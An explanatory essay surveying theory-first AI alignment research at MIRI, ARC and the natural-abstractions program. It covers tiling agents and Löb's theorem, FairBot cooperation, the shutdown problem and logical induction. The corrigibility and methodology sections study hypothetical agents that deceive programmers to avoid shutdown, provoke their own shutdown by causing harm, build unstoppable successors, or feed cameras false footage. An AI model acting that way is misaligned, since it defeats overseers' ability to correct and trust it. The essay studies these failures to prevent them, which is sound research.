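# The track record of theory-first alignment research done with little compute

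## What the three programs set out to do, and how a research record can be judged

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. The problem arises because nobody writes the behavior of a modern AI system line by line. The core of such a system is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output. The operations use adjustable numbers called weights, and the largest networks have trillions of them. During training, a program gives the network examples or tasks, scores its outputs and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that improves the score. The finished network scores well on its training inputs, but nobody can tell by reading the weights how it will behave on other inputs.

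Paul Christiano, who has worked on alignment at the AI company OpenAI and at his own nonprofit, describes one weakness of this procedure in *Returning to ARC* (2026). A developer who sees a model misbehave can penalize the behavior and train again. But the penalty also favors a model that misbehaves only where it predicts it won't be caught, and that model looks the same from the outside as a well-behaved one.

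In theory-first alignment research, researchers try to get definitions, theorems or algorithms right on paper before relying on experiments with large models. Most alignment research today consists of experiments on existing models. Three theory-first programs have records long enough to examine: agent foundations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the work of Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), and the natural abstractions agenda of John Wentworth and David Lorell. All three rely mainly on thinking labor, the time that human or AI researchers spend on concepts, proofs and arguments. They use little compute, the computing power needed to train and run models.

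### The case for theory before experiment

The systems that worry these researchers most do not exist yet, so nobody can test them. Testing weaker systems helps only if the stronger ones behave similarly. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate the difficulty with a 2002 experiment in which two engineers, Bird and Layzell, used a search algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the features the simulation's designers thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that good test results and a feeling that the system will keep working are not enough when a mistake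 could be catastrophic.

They also ask for a formal understanding, which includes both a precise statement of the problem the system should solve and an explanation of why this particular system solves it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but work on the statement can begin at once. Their example is computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from a position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but a programmer can use the description to know what a practical shortcut should approximate.

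The analogy makes the program look somewhat better than it should, because Shannon had the complete rules of chess and alignment has no agreed rules. Christiano concedes this about his own version of the approach in *My research methodology* (2021), where he calls the problem statement "incredibly imprecise". He points to cryptography as a field that started out equally vague. Its founders told informal stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret, and exact definitions of security came later. Soares and Fallenstein also grant that application came before theory in many fields, but they claim that this order is too dangerous for alignment.

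In *The Plan* (2025), the latest of his year-end statements, Wentworth argues from engineering practice that trial and error works well mostly where a solid theory has already narrowed down what to try. Christiano sees a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they do, he expects people to have months or years to find something else while urgent threats take up most human attention, so he wants some of the thinking done beforehand. He also doesn't expect to learn much from watching current methods fail, because he sees a model that tries to take over a government as showing the same behavior, at a larger scale, as one that tries to hack a website to earn its reward.

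The same figures also support an argument against theory-first work. If existing methods could in principle suffice in 70 to 80 percent of cases, disaster is more likely to come from developers applying them badly, and careful practical work does more to prevent that than a new theory. Christiano, replying to a reader of the post, called this one of the main arguments against a project like ARC. In *My research methodology*, he also gave even odds that no large theoretical insight was coming and that experimental work was all that mattered. He therefore wanted theory and experiment to proceed side by side, and he expected the applied effort to exceed the theoretical by orders of magnitude even if the theory succeeded.

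### The three programs

MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced its agenda on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*, which refers to six supporting papers for the details of each major problem. MIRI named the agenda "agent foundations" in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda that it planned to pursue in parallel. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The central question is what it would mean for an agent to reason and decide well when it is part of the world it reasons about.

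In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that receives a stream of bits, considers every computable process that could have produced them, and gives simpler processes more credence. His theory treats the predictor as separate from the stream, so it leaves out the case of a real computer, which is part of the world it predicts and can change that world. Soares and Fallenstein list related gaps: how to reason about mathematical facts that one has no time to work out, how to trust a successor more intelligent than oneself, how to build an agent that accepts correction, and how an agent could learn what people value. They hoped for conceptual tools that later engineers could use to design and check practical systems, and they did not expect anyone to run the ideal agents.

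Christiano founded ARC in April 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*. He had previously led the language model alignment team at OpenAI. ARC began with the problem of eliciting latent knowledge: how to train a model so that its answers match the information it holds internally, even when humans cannot check them. It then turned to explaining neural networks in general. *Returning to ARC* describes the current plan in three steps. Researchers first find a mechanistic explanation of a network's behavior in training, meaning one deduced from its internal workings. They then use the explanation to predict how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Finally, they build that prediction into the training score, so that training selects against hidden misbehavior.

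The plan assumes that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity. Christiano thinks the first assumption is very likely true but gives the second less than even odds. He returned to leading ARC in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI named him to its board that September, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

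Wentworth and Lorell ask whether some abstractions are natural, meaning that very different minds would all arrive at them. An abstraction is a summary that keeps a few details of a thing and drops the rest. *The Plan* uses a gas in a box as its standard example. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds, so detailed knowledge of the starting state soon becomes useless. The energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful to a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because their usefulness depends on the gas rather than the observer.

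If human concepts such as "tree" or "person" are natural in this sense, an AI system probably contains something close to them, and with a good theory, researchers would know where to look. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, describes the intended use as finding the part of an AI that serves as its goal and replacing it with a goal expressed in concepts the AI already has. It is much harder to determine whether "what humans value" is a natural concept than whether "energy" is.

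### What the work consists of

The tools are pen and paper, short computer scripts and, occasionally, a neural network small enough to train on an ordinary machine. Mark Xu, who worked at ARC, describes the routine in *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*. The researcher decides what should happen in a simple case, writes down a general procedure that achieves it, looks for a case where the procedure fails, and starts again. Xu would begin to worry after spending about three days on any one step.

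One of his examples shows how little equipment this takes. Two cameras watch a diamond. Each camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has hacked that camera. The researcher wants a rule that reports whether the diamond is there. "Both cameras show a diamond" fails because it is also true when a thief has hacked both. If a single hack can affect both cameras, each shows a diamond when "diamond" or "hack" is true, and the two terms play the same role in the description. No rule based only on this description can tell them apart. The researcher must then find out whether the problem has no solution in this form or the description lacks some structure that real cases have.

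Much of the theory concerns probability. A probability distribution assigns each possible outcome a number between zero and one, and the numbers add up to one. The expected value of a quantity is its average over the outcomes, weighted by those numbers, so the expected value of a fair die roll is 3.5. The share of randomly chosen mathematics problems that a model solves is also an expected value, if each solved problem counts as one and each failure as zero. Running the model many times gives an estimate of that share, but nobody can yet deduce it from the weights of a large model. Christiano uses this contrast to explain ARC's goal.

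Two quantities are independent if learning one gives no information about the other. The probability that both take particular values is then the product of their separate probabilities. Quantities can also become independent once a third is known. For example, the readings of two thermometers in one room tend to rise and fall together, but once you know the true temperature, the error of one gives you no information about the error of the other.

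A theorem is a statement proved from stated assumptions. It is certain only relative to those assumptions, and no proof can show that a real AI system satisfies them. A conjecture is a statement that its proposers believe but have not proved.

Some of the work, especially ARC's, also applies a worst-case standard, under which a method must succeed in every case that can be coherently described, not just the likely ones. *My research methodology* shows how strict this standard is. In its example, an AI predicts what its cameras will record under each plan, people rate the predicted footage, and the AI picks the plan with the highest rating. Some plan might secretly take over the cameras and feed them false footage that people would rate highly. Christiano did not know whether this would ever happen, but he rejected the method because the scenario was consistent with everything he knew about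 the world.

The standard makes research quick because one story of failure can rule out a proposal that might take months to test. Critics object that the stories involve networks no one would ever train, such as one that simulates the world atom by atom. Christiano answers that a technique that fails on simple forms of thought is unlikely to succeed on complicated ones. That is plausible, but it is based on his not having seen a technique that relies on complexity to work. He also acknowledged that the standard may be impossible to meet.

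### Whether more thinking removes an obstacle sooner

When a program of this kind is stuck, the obstacle is usually conceptual, such as a missing definition or a conjecture that no one can prove. More intellectual work might remove the obstacle sooner, but it might not help if progress depends on an experiment, on an insight that only a few people are in a position to have, or on steps that must happen in a fixed order.

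The last possibility depends on the difference between parallel labor, which people can divide and do at the same time, and serial labor, in which each step needs the result of the one before. If a ten-month project contains five months of serial steps, adding researchers cannot shorten it to less than five months.

Real problems mix the two kinds. Xu quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on how major problems get solved, often over years or decades. Someone solves a simplified case by some method. Others extend the method to a few more cases and notice that it always relies on a certain property. They conjecture that the property holds in general, find counterexamples, and borrow a second method from another field to deal with those. After many such rounds, the problem reduces to one key conjecture, and someone settles it with a new idea. Ten people can try ten simplified cases at once or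 hunt for counterexamples together, but they can't look for counterexamples until someone has noticed the property.

Researchers disagreed from the start about whether machines could do this work. Soares and Fallenstein chose their topics partly because they thought them unsafe to hand over to AI systems. They argued that one can ask a capable machine for better approximations to the rules of probability, but that it is far harder to ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are" before anyone has a theory of probability to judge the answer by. Wentworth takes a similar view in *The Plan*. He expects some of the work to go to AI if time is short, but thinks human understanding will remain the limit because someone has to tell progress from plausible nonsense.

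### Four measures

The three records can be compared on four measures, though each can mislead: what the program proved or built, whether it met its own goal, whether people outside it used the result, and how long the work took compared with its own forecasts.

Proofs and working algorithms are the easiest output to verify, but they may not be relevant to the problem. Solomonoff's predictor is exact and led to tools that are still in use, but it describes a predictor outside the world it predicts. A later theorem about idealized agents can be correct and have the same defect. Counting theorems also undervalues good definitions, which prove nothing by themselves but may be necessary for every later proof.

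Research goals differ in ambition, so a program that meets a modest goal can achieve less than one that falls short of a bold goal. In 2021 Christiano gave himself a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding an alignment strategy for which no one could tell a plausible story of failure. In 2026 he gave ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious aims before superhuman AI makes the researchers' labor obsolete. Failing after stating such odds does not prove a researcher wrong about the method.

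Failure can also be informative. *My research methodology* describes the "consolation prize" of finding a simple, specific case in which misalignment looks unavoidable, which would show why the problem is hard. This is reasonable up to a point, but if a program counts every failure as a discovery, no result could count against it. A failure should count as knowledge when it produces a case definite enough for other people to work on, as the example of two cameras with a single hack does.

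If outside researchers use a program's work, that is evidence of its value that doesn't rely on a small group's opinion of itself. But such use takes time to appear and depends on which topics are in fashion. MIRI chose topics partly because hardly anyone else was studying them, so a small early audience was to be expected. A mention by outsiders is weaker evidence than use. For example, Arb Research's survey includes all three lines of work, along with published critiques of ARC's and Wentworth's, but its editors say they spent only about two hours on each entry.

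A forecast can test a research program only if it is specific enough to turn out wrong. Soares and Fallenstein made no such forecasts about their own problems. They expected the work to help whether advanced AI came in ten years or in a hundred, and they left open whether anyone could solve the problems fully. Christiano wrote in 2026 that if ARC's current bet is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. Wentworth's forecasts were specific enough that a reader of *The Plan* objected that progress looked slow compared with them. A missed date doesn't show why a program is late. The program may have had too few people or been waiting for one idea, and finding out which requires a close look at what was holding up the work at the time.

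## MIRI's first results on self-trust, cooperation and correction

Between 2012 and 2015, MIRI's researchers asked whether an agent can trust a successor that it designs, whether programs that read each other's code can cooperate, and whether people can build an agent that lets them switch it off. They made each question precise enough to prove theorems about it. The obvious answer to the question about trust fails because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic that also makes the answer on cooperation possible.

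### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

An AI system that rewrites itself, or builds a more capable replacement, has to judge the replacement before switching it on. It needs a general reason to expect that whatever the replacement does will be acceptable. It can't predict every move, since a replacement whose moves it could work out in advance would add little. Soares and Fallenstein discuss this problem under the heading "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

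Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a simple version in a 2013 technical draft, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. An agent "tiles" if its decision procedure approves building agents much like itself, so that the pattern repeats from one generation to the next. The most straightforward design, an agent that acts only on proofs, fails to tile because of Löb's theorem.

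Let T be a formal proof system, such as Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. "T ⊢ φ" means that T proves the statement φ. Proofs can be coded as numbers, so arithmetic can also express the statement "there is a proof of φ in T", which logicians write as □φ. Löb's theorem is then:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

T can prove "if φ has a proof in T, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ. Normally, people who use T assume that whatever it proves is true, but T cannot prove this about itself in general.

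Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system then proves that T has no proof of φ. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because the new axiom causes a contradiction only if T proves φ. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must therefore be inconsistent. The new axiom thus contradicts T, so T proves φ. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that Gödel's theorem is in turn the special case of Löb's in which φ is a contradiction.

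A parent agent that takes an action only if T proves it safe might consider building a successor with the same rule and the same T.

1. Building the successor is itself an action, so the parent needs a proof in T that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. The parent knows the successor's rule. If the successor performs some action b, then T contains a proof of "b is safe".
3. To get from "T contains a proof that b is safe" to "b is safe", the parent needs T to prove □(b is safe) → (b is safe), for every b that the successor might choose.
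4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a given b only if T already proves that b is safe.

The parent would therefore have to prove in advance that every action open to the successor is safe, including the dangerous ones. Suppose one of these actions is cutting the power to a hospital. If T could prove that any proof of this action's safety would be correct, T would also prove that the action is safe, and both agents would be free to take it. A sound system cannot prove that, so the parent cannot approve the successor. The argument also applies when the "successor" is the same agent a minute later.

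One repair uses a numbered series of proof systems, each with an added axiom that the system below it is trustworthy. An agent using system 100 can approve a successor using system 99, which can approve one using system 98. But each generation reasons with a weaker system than its parent, while self-improvement requires a stronger one, and an agent using the lowest system can't approve any successor. Another repair hard-codes permission for the agent to build any successor whose code contains the same rule, with no proof needed. This agent can never move to a better proof system, and the rule gives it no reason to believe that the successor is safe.

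A more promising repair drops the requirement of proof. An agent that reasons with probabilities can be very confident in its successor's conclusions without proving that they are all true. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't block such agents, but he gave no positive result. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, where utility measures how well an outcome serves the agent's goal. These agents use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. MIRI's logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements, also have a form of self-trust.

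It is unclear how much the obstacle matters in practice. Engineers routinely verify useful facts about particular programs, although no procedure can do so for every program, and nobody builds AI systems that act only on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proved that an attractive design fails and identified the step where it fails, but they did not find a way for an agent to approve equally strong successors without drawbacks. Use of this work outside MIRI is hard to find. The *Tiling agents* topic page on the web forum LessWrong lists posts from 2013 to 2024, but many of the people who kept working on the question, including Demski, had worked at MIRI.

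Researchers refined the work at MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013, and the draft appeared in 2013. Positive results for probabilistic agents, for which MIRI had set no target date, took about twelve more years and are still only sketches.

### FairBot and cooperation by proof

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who follow this reasoning get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

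In the 1980s, game theorists began to study a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players are programs and each receives the other's source code before choosing. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit this program, but two copies will defect against each other if someone renames a variable in one of them. Running the opponent's code to predict its choice doesn't work either, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

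*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposed programs that reason about each other through proofs. The simplest, FairBot, searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

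It is less obvious what happens when FairBot meets FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. Call the programs FairBot 1 and FairBot 2. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates". The proof that both are true has five steps, with "∧" meaning "and":

1. By the definition of the programs, □A → B and □B → A. Each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
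2. Putting these together gives (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. This is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as φ. PA therefore proves A ∧ B.

Both programs find the proofs they are looking for, so both cooperate. The tie between cooperation and defection breaks in favor of cooperation because the programs act on a proof of cooperation. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who had proved it in an unpublished draft. The programs don't have to be copies of each other. They can be written in different programming languages and even, within limits, rely on different proof systems.

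FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates and that a player could exploit without risk. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. FairBot passes the DefectBot test, but only because PrudentBot runs this test in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot provided PA contains no false proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot prove that it contains no such proof.

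The reference to DefectBot is necessary. If PA proves that a program cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. If that program checks only how its opponent acts toward it, it cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

Barasz and colleagues also looked for a sense in which one of these programs is the best and found none. Almost any program has an opponent that punishes it. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. In games with several good outcomes, proof-based programs still have to bargain over which one to choose. The setup is also artificial, since it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and may require enormous computations. Barasz and colleagues therefore claimed to have shown that such cooperation is possible, but did not claim that it is practical.

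Their proofs concern idealized agents that can search through infinitely many proofs. They argued that agents with a limited search would behave the same way, since logicians already knew bounded variants of Löb's theorem. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, worked out the details. His FairBot with bound k checks only proofs up to length k and defects if it finds none. Two such programs defect when k is tiny, but Critch proved that they cooperate once k is large enough, even though one might expect programs with a huge k, say 10 to the power of 100, to search to the limit, find nothing and defect. The result therefore holds for programs that someone could write, though perhaps only for ones that need too much computation to run in practice. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a version in 2019.

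This result is the most complete of MIRI's early successes. The researchers wanted programs that could cooperate without having identical code and without being open to exploitation, and they proved that their programs met both conditions. They did not find a standard of optimal play or a practical decision theory. With help from Slepnev's existing proof, the work took nine months to go from the April 2013 workshop to a preprint dated January 2014.

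People outside MIRI have also used it. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites both the original paper and Critch's theorem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reproduces the FairBot argument in an appendix to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium, meaning neither player gains by submitting a different program. *Math for AI safety* reports that a computer has checked a proof of this kind of cooperation. These uses extend the theory of programs that play games, but none makes a deployed AI system safer.

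### The shutdown problem

An agent that pursues almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it achieves less of the goal afterward. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. To study a small part of this, they imagined an agent with a shutdown button and looked for a utility function that would meet five conditions:

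1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause others to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In their model the agent takes one action, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action. The obvious design gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does, but the size of that reward is a problem.

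Suppose an agent's normal task is worth 10 and there is a 50 percent chance that someone presses its shutdown button. The agent can give up 1 unit of task value either to lower that chance to 10 percent, for example by deceiving its programmers, or to raise it to 90 percent. With a shutdown reward of 2, doing nothing is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 and lowering the chance is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so the agent resists shutdown. With a reward of 20, doing nothing is worth 15 and raising the chance is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, so the agent tries to get itself shut down. If it can't reach the button, it might do something harmful so that people will press it.

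A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives in this example, but the value of the task changes as the agent acts and learns. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a proposal by Armstrong called utility indifference, which adjusts the reward automatically. Write U_N for the normal utility and U_S for a utility that favors shutting down. If someone presses the button after a first action a, the agent receives U_S + f(a), where

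f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

E is the expected value given what follows the bar. The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Its total expected utility is then the same whether or not the button is pressed, so it will not give up even a little task value to change the chance of a press. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down, because f(a) depends only on the first action and cannot affect its choice of the second.

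The same compensation makes the agent careless about condition 4. For example, an agent running a construction project might write the software for the heavy machinery. Making the machines stop when someone presses the button would take slightly more work. If they keep running after a press, U_S falls, but f(a) rises by the same expected amount and cancels the loss, so the agent leaves out the shutdown function to save the work. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will sacrifice any amount of safe shutdown for even the smallest gain in normal utility.

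The agent also mishandles bad luck, because before the observation it acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss will give it a utility of 10 if heads and 0 if tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the formula assigns 10 after a press as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates condition 3. An agent that can't press its own button might plan to do damage whenever things go badly, so that people shut it down.

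Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with the machines, but an agent that uses it acts as if it held false beliefs and takes bad gambles. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin example. They found condition 4 harder because it conflicts with condition 5. The agent cannot both pursue its normal goal exactly as before and spend effort on keeping its successors easy to stop. They also had no definition of shutting down for an agent that is halfway through constructing a building. They called the problem "wide open", and MIRI's announcement of 18 October, *New paper* (2014), repeated that no proposal met all the conditions.

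A decade later, Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, claims a framework that meets all five conditions. He first proves that no single reward, added up over time, can meet them in every environment where an agent can switch itself off for zero reward, can rewire its reward to a higher constant, and receives positive reward in some catastrophic states. He then replaces the single reward with five separate rewards for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. He caps the task reward and sets the weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure of deference or honesty.

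His exact theorem covers a game with a single round. The agent can act at once, which disables the switch, wait for a person to allow or stop the action, or turn itself off. The highest-priority reward is +1 for waiting and −1 for either alternative, so the agent unsurprisingly waits. Condition 4 has no role in a single round. Nayebi covers it in a longer game where agents can create copies, but the guarantee there is weaker. The chance of a violation stays below a bound if training gets each reward nearly right and the agent plans almost optimally. He also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent an attacker has modified, whether it will ever violate the conditions, though checks over a limited period are feasible.

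These assumptions leave much of the 2015 difficulty in place. Soares and colleagues had rejected penalties for deception because a capable agent could look for ways to influence people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Nayebi defines truthfulness in a small formal language where every message is either true or false, so an agent can mislead people with carefully chosen true statements and still earn the full reward. He treats learning accurate rewards as an ordinary machine-learning problem. If that is right, he has reduced the shutdown problem to one that engineers know how to work on. But a large part of the original worry was whether anyone could specify such rewards for a very capable agent.

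Other recent proposals change the problem by dropping condition 3. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, suggests giving an AI the goal of being shut down, and shutting it down once its general capability passes a set level. This brings back the danger that the agent will manipulate people into shutting it down, which Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, argues is manageable. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown. It asks only that agents not resist shutdown requests in specified circumstances, a weaker requirement that an engineer could more plausibly meet.

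Soares and colleagues proved six theorems but failed to build a corrigible agent, as they themselves reported. Their work is nevertheless the most widely used of MIRI's early results, because its five conditions and two counterexamples are precise enough that philosophers and computer scientists outside MIRI's program still start from them. Soares and colleagues gave no date for a solution and said only that it might take significant research. More than ten years later, every claimed solution relies on added assumptions or answers a narrower question.

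## Logical induction, a theory of uncertainty about mathematics

FairBot and its relatives either find a proof or fail to find one. *Math for AI safety* points out that their design includes no way to represent 90 percent confidence in a statement while they search for a proof. In 2016 MIRI's researchers proposed a general theory of such partial confidence, called logical induction.

Before computing the 87,653rd digit of pi, most people would put the probability that it is a 7 at about 10 percent, since there are ten digits and no reason to favor one. The digit is a fixed mathematical fact that anyone with a computer can work out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why ordinary probability theory rules out the 10 percent answer. One of the theory's laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows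 logically from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

The law causes no trouble for a coin toss, because thinking can't reveal how the coin landed, but thinking alone can remove uncertainty about pi. The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950. Some later proposals let a reasoner ignore an implication until proving it, but they don't specify what probabilities the reasoner should assign in the meantime.

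### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

Garrabrant and his coauthors treat probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10 percent. Every day the reasoner posts prices and must buy or sell at them. Meanwhile, a slow "deductive process" outputs theorems, as a community of mathematicians might add checked proofs to a database.

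A trader is a program that reads the history of prices and places orders each day. It is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From then on it pays 50 cents a day for a share worth $1, so its gains grow without limit.

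To define this kind of success in general, one has to value shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted yet. A "plausible world" on day n labels every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with all theorems published so far. Each plausible world gives a trader's holdings some value. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. The logical induction criterion is then:

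A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

The plausible worlds make the criterion stronger than a rule that pays out only on proofs. Suppose someone proves "A or B", but neither A nor B has a proof. A trader who bought ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents has spent $5, and the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) observes that without plausible worlds, the market would only forecast which sentences have proofs. Valuing shares across these worlds means that even an unprovable sentence can have a sensible price, and that the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to $1 in the limit.

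The logical induction criterion weakens an older standard of rationality. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts it, and the classical argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them is open to one. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem that you don't can make a Dutch book against you, so you would have to know all of mathematics to meet the classical standard. A logical inductor only needs protection against strategies that a program can find in reasonable time. The exact cutoff is a matter of convenience, and a stricter one would give a less capable inductor that runs faster.

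### How the algorithm sets its prices

It isn't obvious that any market can meet the criterion. Consider the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy. Otherwise it is false and they should sell. A trader that switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would therefore profit at any price. To prevent this, Garrabrant and his coauthors require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must order nothing at some price in between.

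Their algorithm works in four steps:

1. List the traders. The algorithm goes through all pairs of a program and a time limit, and a program that exceeds its limit places no order. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list. Trader k starts on day k, so only finitely many are active on any day.
2. Cap their losses. Each trader gets a copy for every whole-dollar budget b. The algorithm shrinks a copy's orders whenever they could push its losses past b dollars in some plausible world.
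3. Combine them. The algorithm multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^−(k+b) and adds everything up. The combined trader can lose at most $2. If any single trader gained without limit, the combined trader would too, because it receives a fixed share of those gains.
4. Find prices at which the combined trader cannot profit. Imagine a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, but never goes below $0 or above $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the combined trader orders nothing, except that it may buy at $1 or sell at $0, and neither can earn money.

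The exact fixed point may involve numbers that a computer cannot write down, so the algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices at which the combined trader earns at most 2^−n dollars on day n. These earnings total at most $1 over all days. The combined trader therefore never exploits the market, and by step 3 neither does any efficient trader.

A simplified case with two traders shows how the prices adjust. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. In round n, traders can buy and sell shares in the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". After each round, someone proves the sentence by running the program on that input. Trader A bets that the pattern will continue and orders 1 − p shares at price p. Trader B treats each sentence as a coin toss and orders 0.5 − p shares, where a negative order is a sale.

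If the two have equal weight, their orders cancel when (1 − p) + (0.5 − p) = 0, which gives a price of 75 cents. A buys a quarter of a share from B. When the proof arrives, A gains 6.25 cents and B loses the same amount. If the price stayed at 75 cents forever, A would exploit the market, gaining 6.25 cents a round while risking less than 19 cents at a time. But a copy of B with a budget of $1 has nothing left after 16 rounds. Only A's order then remains, and it is zero only at a price of $1, so in round 17 the market assigns the new sentence probability 1 before anyone has run the program on input 17. In the full algorithm, copies of B with larger budgets last longer but carry less weight, so the price climbs more gradually.

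### What a logical inductor can be proved to do

The paper proves most of its theorems the same way. If the prices lacked some desirable property, an efficient trader could profit from the defect forever, which would violate the criterion.

Convergence is the simplest case. If a sentence's price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, so every price must eventually settle. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. Provable sentences get probability 1, refutable ones get 0, and sentences that the axioms leave open get something strictly between. These limiting properties aren't impressive by themselves. Abram Demski had published an algorithm with consistent limiting probabilities in 2012, and getting only the provable sentences right is trivial, because a program can price every sentence at $0 and switch to $1 when it finds a proof.

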